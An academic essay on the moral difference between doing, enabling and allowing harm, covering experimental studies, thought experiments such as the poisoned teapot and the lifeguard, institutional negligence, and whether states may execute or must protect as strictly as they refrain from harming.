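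Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), tested whether ordinary people recognize enabling harm as a third category. They ran three online experiments, each with a different group of 240 people in the United States. Each participant read one of eight stories in which a cart injures a man named Tom at the bottom of a hill. Another man, John, pushes the cart, fails to stop it with a rock, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way. In half of the stories, John knows that Tom will get hurt and could easily avoid it. In the other half, he has no way of knowing.

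In the first experiment, participants chose whether to call the case "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Does he know? | Chose "allowing" over "doing" | Chose "enabling" from three labels | Average agreement that he should compensate Tom |
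|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Pushes the cart | No | 43% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Removes a rock | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Removes a rock | No | 80% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Puts down a rock | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Puts down a rock | No | 60% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Fails to stop the cart | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Fails to stop the cart | No | 93% | 17% | 2.6 |

When participants had only two labels, they were more divided about moving a rock than about failing to stop the cart. With three labels, "enabling" was the most common answer whenever John moved a rock, though sometimes by a tiny margin. When John knowingly removed a rock, 11 of the 30 participants chose "enabling", 10 chose "doing" and 9 chose "allowing". Another awkward result for Barry and colleagues is that 53% chose "enabling" when John unknowingly pushed the cart, which philosophers regard as a plain case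 of doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" for any contribution to harm that they did not want to blame on John.

The compensation ratings support the idea that people treat enabling differently from both doing and allowing, but enabling never fell clearly between the two. Participants treated moving a rock much like pushing the cart when John knew about the danger, and like failing to stop the cart when he did not. With only 30 people per story, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Participants also rated whether John should compensate Tom, not how much he should give up.

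### Whose barrier is it?

Woollard agrees that people who do harm generally owe more than people who enable it, and that enablers owe more than people who stand by. But she objects that whether someone may remove a barrier depends greatly on who owns it. In a variant of her case about Bob's snakebite, a parked car is all that protects Victor from the boulder, and Bob needs it to reach the hospital. She thinks Bob may drive away if the car is his own but not if it is Victor's, even though Victor will die if Bob takes the car, whoever owns it.

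Woollard explains this by saying that Bob does harm if he takes Victor's car. People can normally assume that others will leave alone the property they are using, so the car's absence counts as part of the sequence that kills Victor. If the car is Bob's, its absence is only a condition that lets the boulder through. On Barry and Øverland's account, Bob enables harm in both cases.

Barry answers that two cases can belong to the same category without being equally bad. Someone who refuses to save a life when they would lose almost nothing behaves much worse than someone who refuses because they would lose both legs, yet both allow harm. It is likewise worse for Bob to take Victor's car than his own, because doing so violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would lose less by leaving Victor's car behind. The two sides agree on this, but differ over how to classify taking Victor's car.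 Even so, the ladder becomes a less useful guide to how much a person must give up, because knowing that someone is on the middle step helps little without also knowing who owns the barrier.

### Failing in a moderate duty

In *The Implications of Failing to Assist* (2014), Barry and Øverland argue that someone who fails to help a person at one time may have to give up much more to help that person later. In the invented example, Sue, the passer-by, was required to wreck a $500 bicycle to protect Bill, but not a $5,000 motorbike. Suppose she has both, refuses to use the bicycle, and a moment later can stop the cart only with the motorbike. The motorbike's price no longer excuses her, because she could have saved Bill for $500.

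Barry suggests in his *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* (2019) that most rich people have consistently failed to make even moderate sacrifices to help the poor. If so, they may now have to give up substantially more than they originally had to. This brings him closer to Singer's conclusion, though for a different reason.

Others may sometimes force people to make the sacrifices they have a duty to make. Barry thinks that if a man refuses to muddy his boots to save a child, a rescuer may muddy them without wronging him. But someone who emptied Bob's bank account to save the neighbour's child would be taking more than Bob is required to give. This might be justified, since a life is at stake, but it would infringe Bob's rights, and the person who did it would owe him compensation.

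Laura Valentini doubts that every duty to help is enforceable. In her example, Tony could spend a free hour helping Sam, a near stranger, to pass an exam. If Sam fails, he will fall into a severe depression that ruins his chances of a decent job. Tony may have a duty to help, but it seems wrong to force him. Barry answers that people are normally responsible for coping with their own exam results. In Barry's version, a trapdoor will drop Sam into a pool with an alligator if he fails, and Barry thinks Tony does have to help.

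Philosophers disagree more sharply about how much force others may use to enforce these duties. In *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities* (2019), Burri and Christie imagine a mudslide that could kill two villagers. In one version, a bystander could run to warn them. In another, a traveller will make the mudslide deadly by crossing a passage immediately instead of waiting. Burri and Christie accept that the bystander need not risk their life to give the warning, whereas the traveller must wait even if a murderer is close behind. But if either culpably fails in their duty, others may do the same amount of harm to them, and may even kill them if nothing less would save the villagers. They argue that duties to help have limits so that people can live their own lives. Anyone can keep that freedom by making a moderate sacrifice before it is too late, so those who refuse need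 no further protection.

Barry disagrees, because the traveller gives rise to harm and the bystander does not. He thinks people may kill a motorist who negligently failed to check the brakes, if this is the only way to stop the car from permanently disfiguring them, but may not kill a bystander who negligently fails to shout a warning, even if they will otherwise die. But cases of negligence are a weak test of the view that Burri and Christie defend, which is most plausible for people who knowingly refuse an easy rescue. Barry himself accepts that extreme malice can remove the moral difference between contributing to a harm and failing to prevent it.

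### The poisoned teapot

Some people can still prevent a harm they have already set in motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a woman puts lethal poison in a teapot in the morning, and someone will drink from it that afternoon unless she warns them. If she keeps quiet, she allows what she did in the morning to become a killing, even though she does nothing in the afternoon to poison anyone.

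The philosopher Jason Hanna asks what the poisoner should do if she can either warn the drinker or save five other people from drowning. It seems she must warn the drinker. But if she were merely choosing between letting one person die and letting five die, she should save the five. Keeping quiet about the poison is therefore harder to justify than merely allowing a death.

Hanna's other test compares keeping quiet with doing harm. Five people are about to drink from the teapot, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent person lying unconscious on a narrow mountain road. It seems wrong for her to do this. But if keeping quiet were as hard to justify as killing, she should drive on, because someone who cannot avoid killing either one person or five should kill the one, as Foot thought about the driver of the runaway tram. The poisoner's duty to warn therefore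 seems less strict than the duty not to harm, though stricter than an ordinary duty to prevent harm.

Ingmar Persson argues that defenders of the doctrine can't easily explain such a duty. They can explain why the poisoner may not drive over the person on the road only by giving special importance to what she is doing now, which he finds mysterious. They can explain why she must warn the drinker before she saves five strangers only by saying that she should care more about her own killings than about other deaths, which he thinks has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". Persson also imagines someone whose finger is on a trigger when they feel a spasm coming on. He sees no reason why letting the spasm kill someone should be worse than letting a cause outside the body do so.

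The charge of self-indulgence has a fairly good answer. The drinker would be safe if the poisoner had stayed away, so the drinker has a complaint against her that the drowning strangers do not. Her duty to warn the drinker can rest on that complaint, whether or not she cares about keeping her record clean. It is harder to explain why the present should matter so much. The person on the road has authority over their own body, but so does the worker whom the tram driver kills, and the poisoner will also have killed five people if she stops.

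According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charlotte Franziska Unruh (2021) argues that cases like the teapot are common. They belong to a wider group in which someone is connected to a harm in more than one way, as in many decisions that affect future generations. For example, people whose past carbon dioxide emissions are warming the climate must decide whether to limit the damage. If they do nothing, they are more like the poisoner who keeps quiet than like a passer-by at the pond.

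## Do institutions owe more prevention than individuals do?

Much of the case for letting people refuse to help others is that they have bodies, savings and plans of their own. A city council, a hospital or a company has no body and no private life. If the freedom to let harm happen exists to protect a person's body and private life, institutions may lack that freedom, and their duty to prevent harm may be almost as strong as their duty not to cause it.

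This argument narrows the gap between the two duties only by strengthening an institution's duty to prevent harm. Its duty not to harm remains as strict as before, because a pedestrian has the same authority over their own body whether a private car or a police van is heading for them. An institution might therefore have to spend a great deal on saving lives and still have no right to kill one person to save several.

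Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, takes a more radical view. Utilitarianism judges acts by how much they benefit everyone affected, so it gives no basic importance to whether someone causes a harm or fails to prevent it. Critics object that nobody could live this way, because the calculations would take up all their time and leave no room for affection. Goodin largely accepts this objection to utilitarianism as a personal code, but thinks the circumstances of public life make it "almost indecent to apply any other" theory there. An official's job includes weighing everyone's interests impartially, even though the same impartiality might ruin a friendship.

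Institutions also have abilities that individuals lack. *The moral status of institutional negligence* (Mukherji, 2025) draws on the philosopher Michael Green, who points out that powerful institutions have more information, can change how masses of people behave, and can spread the cost of solving a problem. They can also keep watch around the clock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood warning system costs $2 million a year. Paying for it alone would ruin almost any resident, but a city with a million taxpayers can run it for $2 each per year.

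One reply is that people always bear an institution's costs. If the city adopts 500 such systems, each taxpayer owes $1,000 a year and can't refuse to pay. A company that spends more on safety may pay its staff or shareholders less, or charge its customers more, and some of those customers may be poor. A hospital that pays for a safety programme by dismissing ten nurses puts most of the burden on those nurses. All these people have their own lives to lead, so the personal reasons for limiting the duty to help apply to them even if they don't apply to the institution.

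This reply limits what institutions owe, but they still owe more than an individual does. If a million people can each fairly be asked for $2, an institution that collects the money can do far more than any of them could be required to do alone. How much more depends on who ends up paying and what else they already have to pay for.

### Two sets of principles, or one?

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that institutions and individuals should follow different principles of justice. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, quotes his warning that the two kinds of principle "must not be confused". Rawls's principles of justice for institutions apply to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, legal system and economy. One of them requires institutions, within certain limits, to make the worst-off people as well off as possible.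 Someone choosing a job or selling a house has no such duty. According to *Institutions and Social Justice*, Rawls for the most part requires individuals only to comply with and support just institutions.

Rawls described a division of labour between institutions and individuals. Thousands of fair bargains can together leave some people destitute, and nobody making a single bargain can foresee or correct the overall result. Tax and property laws can correct it, and if they do, people are "left free to advance their ends" without having to check how each purchase affects the distribution of wealth. Rawls was writing about the distribution of advantages, not about accidents or attacks, but the same reasoning could explain why a safety regulator should look for dangers that no shopper could be expected to investigate.

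In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, Murphy (1998) objects that the same fundamental principles should govern institutions and personal conduct. He accepts that leaving most of the work to institutions is useful because it reduces the burden on individuals, but he denies that this justifies separate fundamental principles for institutions. Personal choices also affect how just a society is. Suppose a surgeon will work longer hours only for much higher pay. A government that wants to help the poorest patients may have to pay that much, but only because the surgeon insists. Murphy and the philosopher G. A. Cohen think a commitment to equality should influence such choices too.

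The disagreement matters most when institutions fail. If a government neglects its poorest citizens, then on Rawls's view their richer neighbours should mainly try to reform it. On Murphy's view, whatever made the government's help important also gives the neighbours reason to help directly. But both philosophers can agree that institutions should ordinarily do more than individuals. Murphy's explanation is simpler because it relies only on the fact that institutions can often achieve the same result with less burden on each person.

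### Repairing harm and giving aid

Douglas, in *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification over Aid?*, asks whether institutions owe more to their own victims than to other people in the same condition, as a driver does after injuring a pedestrian. Rectification means repairing or compensating for a harm that one has wrongfully caused, and aid means helping people whom one has not harmed. Douglas compares two principles:

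- **Personal principle:** unless there are weighty enough reasons against it, a person should put rectifying harms they have wrongfully caused before aiding people in a similar position.
- **Institutional principle:** unless there are weighty enough reasons against it, a society's whole set of institutions should put rectifying harms it has wrongfully caused before aiding people in a similar position.

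Neither priority is absolute. Someone who has scratched a billionaire's yacht should still save a drowning child before paying for the damage.

The institutional principle would change how governments treat people. Public health systems usually give priority to patients who need treatment most or would benefit most from it. Under the principle, they might also have to ask whether the state had made a patient ill. Douglas illustrates this with two men called Smith and Jones, who are not the men in Rachels's example. Both belong to a racial minority that the state used to exclude from the ordinary property market. The exclusion forced Smith to live on contaminated land, where a toxin gave him a condition that causes recurrent headaches. Jones has the same condition because of a genetic mutation.

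Both men have been receiving a treatment that partly relieves the headaches. When the government adopts the institutional principle, Smith gets a complete cure and Jones loses his treatment. This seems unfair to Jones, who has the same symptoms, would benefit just as much from the cure, and had no control over what caused his illness. Supporters of the principle may reject this idea of fairness, so Douglas treats the case as a reason to look for a positive argument for the principle, not as a refutation.

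One way to try to derive the institutional principle from the personal one is to assume that whenever a moral principle is correct for persons, its closest equivalent is correct for institutions. Douglas sees no reason to believe this, since persons and institutions are very different. Rawls's division of labour also gives a reason to expect their principles to differ.

The second way is to find a deeper moral reason that supports both principles. Douglas examines six candidates, starting with the attitude people show when they neglect their victims. A reckless cyclist, Anne, knocks Ben over and rides on, which suggests she does not care what she did to him. But suppose a gust of wind has just knocked over another pedestrian, Claire, and Anne can help only one of them. She helps Claire and apologizes profusely to Ben. Anne has shown remorse, but she has still broken the personal principle.

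A supporter could answer that Ben has a special claim on Anne because she violated his rights. Douglas thinks this still doesn't explain why a violation of rights creates a special claim when a gust of wind does not. Arguing that rectification cancels the original wrong doesn't help either. If harming people is wrong for reasons beyond its effects on their welfare, compensation may restore Ben's welfare without undoing the wrong. Returning stolen property may be an exception.

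Two other possible reasons to put rectifying harm before giving aid are practical. Rectification may burden people less, since their victims are usually nearby and remorse makes helping them easier. But morality could limit people's burdens more directly by giving priority to whatever burdens them least. A duty to rectify may also deter people from causing harm. Douglas replies that a duty either to compensate the victim or to help someone else in a similar position would deter people just as well, if both options were equally burdensome.

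The last candidate comes from the legal theorists Tony Honoré and Stephen Perry, who argue that people must own the outcomes of their actions, because otherwise they would have no continuing history or character and would hardly be persons. Douglas allows that this argument may support the personal principle. But a society's institutions include laws and voting procedures, which are not agents. Even if the whole set of institutions counted as an agent, few people would think its agency worth protecting for its own sake.

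Douglas concludes that the personal principle gives no support to the institutional one. He also doubts that people can simply see that the institutional principle is true, because children get constant practice in judging how people treat one another but little in judging complex institutions.

His answer about deterrence is less convincing for institutions than for persons. A ministry that had poisoned some land could help whichever strangers cost it least or won it most praise, instead of its victims. And people who expect compensation have a reason to find out what the ministry did and expose it, which they would lack if the money went to someone else. This practical case for compensation holds whether or not a ministry has a character of its own. But it supports paying Smith for his injury more clearly than it supports taking away Jones's treatment.

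Douglas's argument also has little bearing on the duty not to harm. He points out that someone can deny that rectification has any special priority and still think that avoiding harming people matters more than aiding them.

### The people who uphold the rules

The philosopher Thomas Pogge is the only author Douglas knows of who explicitly accepts the institutional principle. Pogge holds that a society should give priority to medical conditions "whose incidence it substantially contributes to". More generally, he asks people to think of themselves as imposing rules on one another as well as living under them, and so to care about how the rules treat people, not only how well off everyone ends up.

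Pogge applies this view to world poverty. He argues that the institutions of rich countries help to cause it, so the citizens who uphold them have a duty to stop doing harm, which is stricter than a duty to be generous. *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (Cruft, 2005) explains that this makes the duty to reform those institutions as urgent as a killer's duty to stop killing. Pogge gives the example of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which extended drug patents around the world. He attributes millions of deaths from AIDS and other treatable diseases to the suppression of cheap generic medicines. If he is right, the rules prevented other people from supplying medicine, rather than merely failing to supply it.

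Pogge can also answer the objection that institutions are not real agents, because the citizens and officials who design and uphold them are agents and can have a personal duty to repair the harm that results. But Douglas shows that such personal duties can conflict with the institutional principle. He imagines someone who influenced one set of institutions in a way that burdened the people living under it. A second set has placed a similar burden on other people, through no fault of this person. The person can now reform the second set to relieve one group or the other. The personal duty to repair harm favours the first group, but the institutional principle favours the second.

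Pogge's view is more persuasive as a reason to change harmful rules than as a way to decide who gets treatment. People can end a rule that keeps medicine from the sick without favoring one patient over another. But his view makes a country's obligations depend on how much harm its institutions have caused, which economists may never be able to settle.

### Twenty bystanders and one lifeguard

Institutions can strengthen duties to prevent harm by deciding who has to fulfil them. In *Mediating Duties*, Shue (1988) points out that every right takes effort and resources to guarantee, even the right not to be attacked, because communities must protect their members from one another. Each person can refrain from attacking others without instructions, but preventing attacks by other people is harder to organize, and a police force assigns that job to particular people.

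In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin calls special responsibilities "distributed general duties". His example is a crowded beach where a swimmer is drowning. If nobody is closer or stronger, everyone has the same general duty to help, but if everyone dives in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. If there is a lifeguard, the duty falls on that person because they were appointed, even if the bathers chose them for being a strong swimmer.

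Suppose twenty people use a beach all summer, and each has a duty to pay up to $1,000 to keep swimmers from drowning. A lifeguard would cost $10,000 for the season. None of them has a duty to pay that much alone, but if all twenty split the cost equally, each pays only $500.

Before twenty people hire a lifeguard, each of them can wait for one of the others to rescue a swimmer in trouble. Once they have hired one, the lifeguard must attempt the rescue. The twenty must pay their shares and keep out of the way, stepping in only if the lifeguard is clearly failing. Goodin adds this back-up duty because onlookers may otherwise stand by while the person in charge botches the rescue. He also thinks that people who want to bathe without having to rescue anyone must make sure that there is a lifeguard. If nobody has been assigned a duty, everybody remains responsible for it, just as all the doctors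 in a hospital are responsible for a patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor.

Some of the twenty may refuse to pay. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty belongs to the group until a fair procedure divides it among them. Justice then requires each person to do only their own share. If five refuse to pay for the lifeguard, the other fifteen would have to pay about $667 each. That is less than $1,000, but on this view justice still requires only $500 from each, although the fifteen may have a humanitarian duty to cover the rest. If eleven refuse, the other nine would have to pay about $1,111 each, which is more than any of them must give up.

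The article applies the same reasoning to Alice, who tries to organize a rescue while the other bystanders ignore her. It concludes that she has a strong moral reason, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, to save the swimmer on her own, but no duty of justice. This seems too lenient, because the swimmer is in just as much danger as if Alice were alone on the beach, and the rescue may be no greater a burden for Alice.

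Stephanie Collins argues that an unorganized crowd can't have a duty, because it has no way of making decisions, but that its members can each have a duty to help form a group that can make decisions. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, applies this idea to harms that many people produce together without coordinating. In one of Kahn's cases, twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they form a gas that kills six people.

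Under a principle based on Derek Parfit's work, only the twenty users of A would be responsible, since they are the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. Kahn objects that this is unfair to them and unreliable, because the gas will still form if even one of the twenty ignores the duty. Asking all ninety people to hold back is safer but requires more sacrifice than necessary. A government could ban whichever chemical is easiest to replace and make everyone share the cost.

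According to Kahn, governments usually handle such problems better than individuals because they can assign complicated roles, divide the burden fairly and choose one rule for everyone to follow when several would work. More people will also comply, because they accept the government's authority, fear a penalty or trust that others will do their part. Kahn therefore argues that individuals should work together to create or reform institutions that can prevent the harm. If the harm is imminent, they should also avoid contributing to it in the meantime.

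Corinna Mieth, a philosopher at the University of Bochum, argues more broadly that the strength of a duty depends on whether basic goods are at stake and on how feasible, definite and burdensome the duty is, not on whether it requires people to act or to refrain. Institutions can change how feasible, definite and burdensome a duty is. The beach example supports part of this view. Before the twenty hire a lifeguard, their duty to prevent drownings is vague and potentially expensive. Afterwards, each owes a definite $500. But however well the beach was organized, it would still be wrong for the lifeguard to drown one swimmer to save two others.

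Being assigned a job also limits what someone is responsible for. A lifeguard has no special duty to watch the next beach, and a rich company does not acquire a lifeguard's duties just because it could afford to hire one. Its wealth may be a good reason to give it the job, but it doesn't have those duties until someone assigns them or the company takes them on.

### Can a company be at fault?

An institution can fail to take precautions even when nobody in it wants anyone to get hurt. Lawyers call this negligence when it breaches a duty of care and causes harm. A standard example is Rick, a roofer who throws leftover materials to the ground at the end of the day without checking whether anyone is below. Some philosophers think people like Rick deserve no moral blame because they are unaware of the risk. Seana Shiffrin disagrees, arguing that negligent people often fail to notice a danger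 because they have let their own goals crowd out their concern for others.

Mukherji accepts much of this but thinks Shiffrin exaggerates how much control people have over their characters. A professor who forgets to write down an appointment with a student may have just received terrible news, or may have a mental limitation that no effort could overcome. Powerful institutions have fewer excuses because their character, on Mukherji's account, consists of their policies, priorities, habits and ways of making decisions, which they usually have the resources to change.

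Courts often ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Mukherji proposes a similar test for institutions, under which an institution is culpably negligent if it breaches a duty in a way it could have foreseen and prevented had it developed a reasonably virtuous character. An institution with that character would protect employees who report problems, place checks on its most powerful members and listen to the people its decisions affect.

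Mukherji applies the test to a company that makes self-driving cars. Its software cannot detect a certain obstacle, but fixing this would delay an announced launch. Some workers know about the problem and are unsure whether they can safely mention it. If the managers never hear of it, they may not have knowingly ignored a risk, but the company can still be at fault for a culture in which such warnings do not reach them.

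Another example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty. In the 1980s, it made Ghana stop subsidizing its rice farmers as a condition of a loan. Cheaper, subsidized rice from the United States flooded the market, and Ghana's rice production collapsed. It later recovered, but according to Mukherji, a 2005 loan with similar conditions destroyed it again. This is stronger evidence of negligence than a single bad forecast would be, because the Fund could have learned from the first collapse. It is weaker evidence about the Fund's character, since economists who had studied the earlier loan carefully might still have disagreed about what to do.

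Craig Agule raises a problem for any theory that traces negligence back to earlier choices. If the company's directors knew that discouraging complaints was dangerous, they were reckless, which is worse than negligent. If they didn't know, it is unclear why they deserve blame for discouraging complaints either. Mukherji answers that people can be responsible for failing to find out what they should have known, like a student who only glances at their notes and expects to pass the exam. This answer is more convincing for a large company than for an individual, because a company can hire people to look full-time for dangers that others miss.

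Mukherji may still overstate how easily institutions can change. A company's habits can outlast the managers who created them, and its current staff may be no more able to reform it than a forgetful professor is to improve their memory. Mukherji acknowledges that inertia, internal resistance and political pressure make reform difficult. The test is therefore most useful when applied to a specific change that someone had the power to make, such as letting the engineers report the undetected obstacle to a person who could postpone the launch.

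## Must a state prevent harm as strictly as it must avoid causing it?

If the threat of execution deters murder, a state that abolishes the death penalty may lose more people to murder than it spares from execution. The American law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that in this case the state has a duty to keep the death penalty. In their view, a government can't excuse the extra murders by saying it merely failed to prevent them.

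Hashem Dezhbakhsh and colleagues used data from 3,054 US counties between 1977 and 1996 to estimate that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. Starting from this estimate, Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies. Package A contains ordinary prison sentences, life sentences without parole and programmes to keep released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If the estimate is right, choosing Package A results in an average of eighteen more murders for every execution avoided. Sunstein and Vermeule deny that this choice is an omission, because the government will always have some policy on murder and can only decide which one.

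Someone could accept all this and still think killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing. How much this matters depends on how many murders an execution prevents. Paul Zimmerman estimated fourteen, and Naci Mocan and Kaj Gittings estimated five. The table uses invented weights to show which choice these estimates support if one killing by the state counts as much as one, four, ten or twenty murders it fails to prevent.

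| Murders each execution prevents | Counts as 1 murder | Counts as 4 | Counts as 10 | Counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Execute | Execute | Execute | Don't execute |
| 14 | Execute | Execute | Execute | Don't execute |
| 5 | Execute | Execute | Don't execute | Don't execute |
| 0 | Don't execute | Don't execute | Don't execute | Don't execute |

Even someone who firmly believes that killing is worse than letting die might have to favour executions if each one prevented eighteen murders. Sunstein and Vermeule point out that most philosophers who condemn killing whatever its consequences make an exception when enough lives are at stake, and they think eighteen lives are about enough.

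Other researchers doubt that executions deter anyone. Steven Levitt, an economist, doubted that rational criminals would fear such a rare punishment. Richard Berk found that the evidence of deterrence becomes much weaker without Texas, which executes more people than any other state. Joanna Shepherd, whose own work supports deterrence, found it in only six of the twenty-seven states that had restored the death penalty, and in thirteen of the others executions seemed to increase murder. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on homicide rates. Sunstein and Vermeule knew of the earlier doubts and asked readers to suppose, for the sake of the moral question, that executions do deter. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, which nobody has established.

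The moral question also arises for the standard of proof in criminal trials. Courts convict people only if their guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and the English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Lee points out in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* that a lower standard would put more murderers in prison, some of whom would otherwise kill again. Blumenson objects in *Killing in Good Conscience* (2007) that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify any injustice by a state, including torture, that reduced similar injustices overall.

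In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein defends the view that states, like private people, have a stricter duty not to harm than to prevent harm. On this view, a police officer on duty may not run over one person to save five from drowning, just as the driver in Foot's example may not. Hosein considers four arguments that accept this difference for private people but deny that it applies to states.

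### Rights cost money

Stephen Holmes and Sunstein argued in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that a state can't respect people's rights just by leaving them alone. To keep innocent people out of prison, it must write rules for arrests and trials, pay people to check that officials follow them, and discipline officials who don't. The duty not to imprison the innocent therefore requires action and money, as does the duty to protect people from crime. Holmes and Sunstein concluded that the two duties do not differ in kind.

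Hosein replies that this argument defeats only the distinction between acting and not acting. Suppose a motorist accidentally drives onto the pavement and is about to hit a pedestrian. Although the motorist has to turn the wheel to avoid the pedestrian, hitting them would still be killing. It would be wrong even if the only way to avoid it were to swerve into a wall and wreck a car the motorist needed to rescue two other people. Similarly, a government that imprisons an innocent person harms that person, however expensive it would have been to avoid the mistake.

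The reply is right about the motorist, but a government consists of many people. A minister who pays for prison inspectors prevents beatings that guards, not the minister, would carry out. Those beatings would count as harm by the minister's own side only if the minister and the guards act as parts of a single agent, the state. This is a reasonable way to see guards who use the state's keys and authority.

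It still doesn't settle how the minister should divide a budget. To use invented figures, suppose a million dollars could pay for either inspectors who would prevent four beatings by guards or street patrols that would prevent ten equally serious beatings by strangers. Hosein thinks the state should give extra weight to the beatings by guards. But funding patrols instead of inspectors resembles running someone over much less than ordering a beating does, so it is unclear how much extra weight they should get.

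### A part in every death

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that a government is never a mere bystander, because its laws shape what people do to each other. If a court rejects a homeowner's lawsuit over a factory's smoke, it gives the factory a right to pollute. They imagine an absolute monarch who has defined homicide, set the limits of self-defence and chosen the penalties. When her subjects kill each other, she can't claim a private person's freedom not to intervene.

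Hosein answers that a government does not kill everyone who would have lived under a different policy. If Foot's driver refuses to run over the man on the road, five people who would otherwise have lived will drown, but the driver will not have killed them.

The argument could instead rely on the extent of a state's influence. A higher tax on cigarettes changes where people shop and work, and so who happens to meet a murderer. But banks, churches and sports clubs also have such effects, and nobody considers them killers. Hosein describes a traveller who accidentally trips a stranger at an airport. The stranger misses her flight and is waiting for another when someone murders her. The murderer, who freely chose to kill her, is responsible for her death. Other people share that responsibility only if they contribute in particular ways, such as encouraging the murderer or deliberately supplying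 a weapon. The Sudanese government contributed in this way when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur.

Lee adds the example of federal speed limits, which Congress repealed in 1995. One study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next decade to the repeal. If a government kills everyone who dies because of its policies, Congress killed those people. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that the benefits of faster travel might justify the deaths, as they say of large road-building projects, which predictably kill some workers. Even so, saying Congress weighed the benefits badly is very different from saying it killed people.

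Hosein's answer works best for murder, where someone else's choice comes between the policy and the death. It works less well when a neglected dam bursts and drowns people, because no such choice comes between the neglect and the deaths. Hosein is right that a state does not authorize everything it fails to forbid, but a regulator who licenses a factory, knowing that the fumes will kill people nearby, does more than fail to forbid and looks more like someone who enables harm. On Barry and Øverland's ranking of how much different agents must sacrifice to prevent or remedy harm, the regulator would owe those people more than a bystander would.

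### Taking away self-help

States also restrict what people may do to protect themselves. Hosein argues that a state can therefore share responsibility for harm it fails to prevent, an argument he finds only hinted at in Holmes and Sunstein's book. In one case, a divorced mother has lost custody of her son and has good reason to believe that his father is abusing him. The law forbids her to rescue the boy herself, so she calls the authorities, who act too late to prevent serious brain damage. She is like someone who is about to fend off an attacker with a cricket bat when a third person ties their hands. That third person shares responsibility for the injuries.

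Hosein notes that this covers only some failures of protection, since many victims could not have defended themselves anyway. He then makes two objections. First, sharing responsibility for a danger does not make the duty to prevent it as strict as the duty not to kill. Suppose the driver in Foot's story had given a villain the harpoon that sank the five people's raft. The driver would have an especially strong duty to rescue them, but it would still be wrong to run over the man on the road to reach them.

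Hosein's second objection is that someone who ties another person's hands wrongs them, whereas a state that restricts self-help ordinarily does not. A single authority can enforce everyone's rights more consistently and impartially than individuals can. If the restrictions make each person safer, the state may fairly impose them, and he infers that it does not wrong those who suffer harm as a result.

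These replies show that the state may not kill an innocent person to make up for failing to protect others, but they still leave it with a demanding duty to protect people. Someone who supplied the harpoon would have to pay far more for a rescue boat than a passer-by would. And Hosein calls the restrictions fair because they make people safer. If a town's police ignored every call, the restrictions would not make residents safer, and those who obeyed them would have a complaint.

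### A special responsibility to protect

Most people think states owe their citizens more help than strangers owe each other, because citizens pay taxes and obey laws in return for protection. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that people the state fails to protect therefore have as strong a complaint as people it harms. Hosein also quotes Goodin's view that public officials must "dirty their hands" for the sake of a greater public good, by making hard choices that would be wrong for private people.

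Hosein uses an example from the legal theorist Michael Moore to test whether a special responsibility removes the difference between causing harm and allowing it. A father in Oklahoma poisoned his eight-year-old son with Halloween candy to collect the boy's life insurance. Moore adds an imaginary mother who had nothing to do with the poisoning but withholds an antidote because she has insured the boy too. Both parents have a special responsibility for their son. Moore thinks both deserve conviction for murder but the father is more to blame, and Hosein concludes that causing harm remains worse than allowing it.

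Most people would probably agree about the parents, but the father may be more to blame partly because he planned the death, whereas the mother only took advantage of it. The comparison also concerns blame, which, as Quinn argued, is a poor guide to how hard an act is to justify.

Hosein also argues more generally that a duty to protect people gives the state extra reason not to harm them as well as extra reason to help them. A bodyguard who ignores an attack on an employer breaks a duty to protect that person, but so does a bodyguard who punches the employer. Hosein concludes that the balance between harming and helping stays the same.

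Lee disagrees, comparing the state to someone who steals from a friend they owe money to. The thief has broken the duty not to steal, but can still repay the debt in full. Hosein's comparison seems closer, because a state that attacks people also fails in its duty to keep them safe.

But adding an extra reason on each side can change the balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that killing a stranger counts 10 points against an official and failing to save one counts 2. The official may not kill one person to save four, since failing to save four counts only 8. If a special responsibility multiplies both figures by five, the official still may not, since the comparison is now 40 against 50. But if it adds 8 points to each figure, killing one person counts 18 and failing to save two counts 20, so saving two would justify killing one. Hosein does not explain why the reasons should combine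 in the way his conclusion requires.

Another of his arguments avoids this difficulty. People can take on special responsibilities only within the limits set by other people's rights. Suppose Ann agrees to stab a stranger with a pen in exchange for a theatre ticket. She has no duty to do it, because the stranger's body was not hers to trade. Similarly, promising to sell someone else's music player would not give her a duty to hand it over. A bodyguard can promise to step in front of a punch but cannot promise to break a bystander's leg, even if this would save the client.

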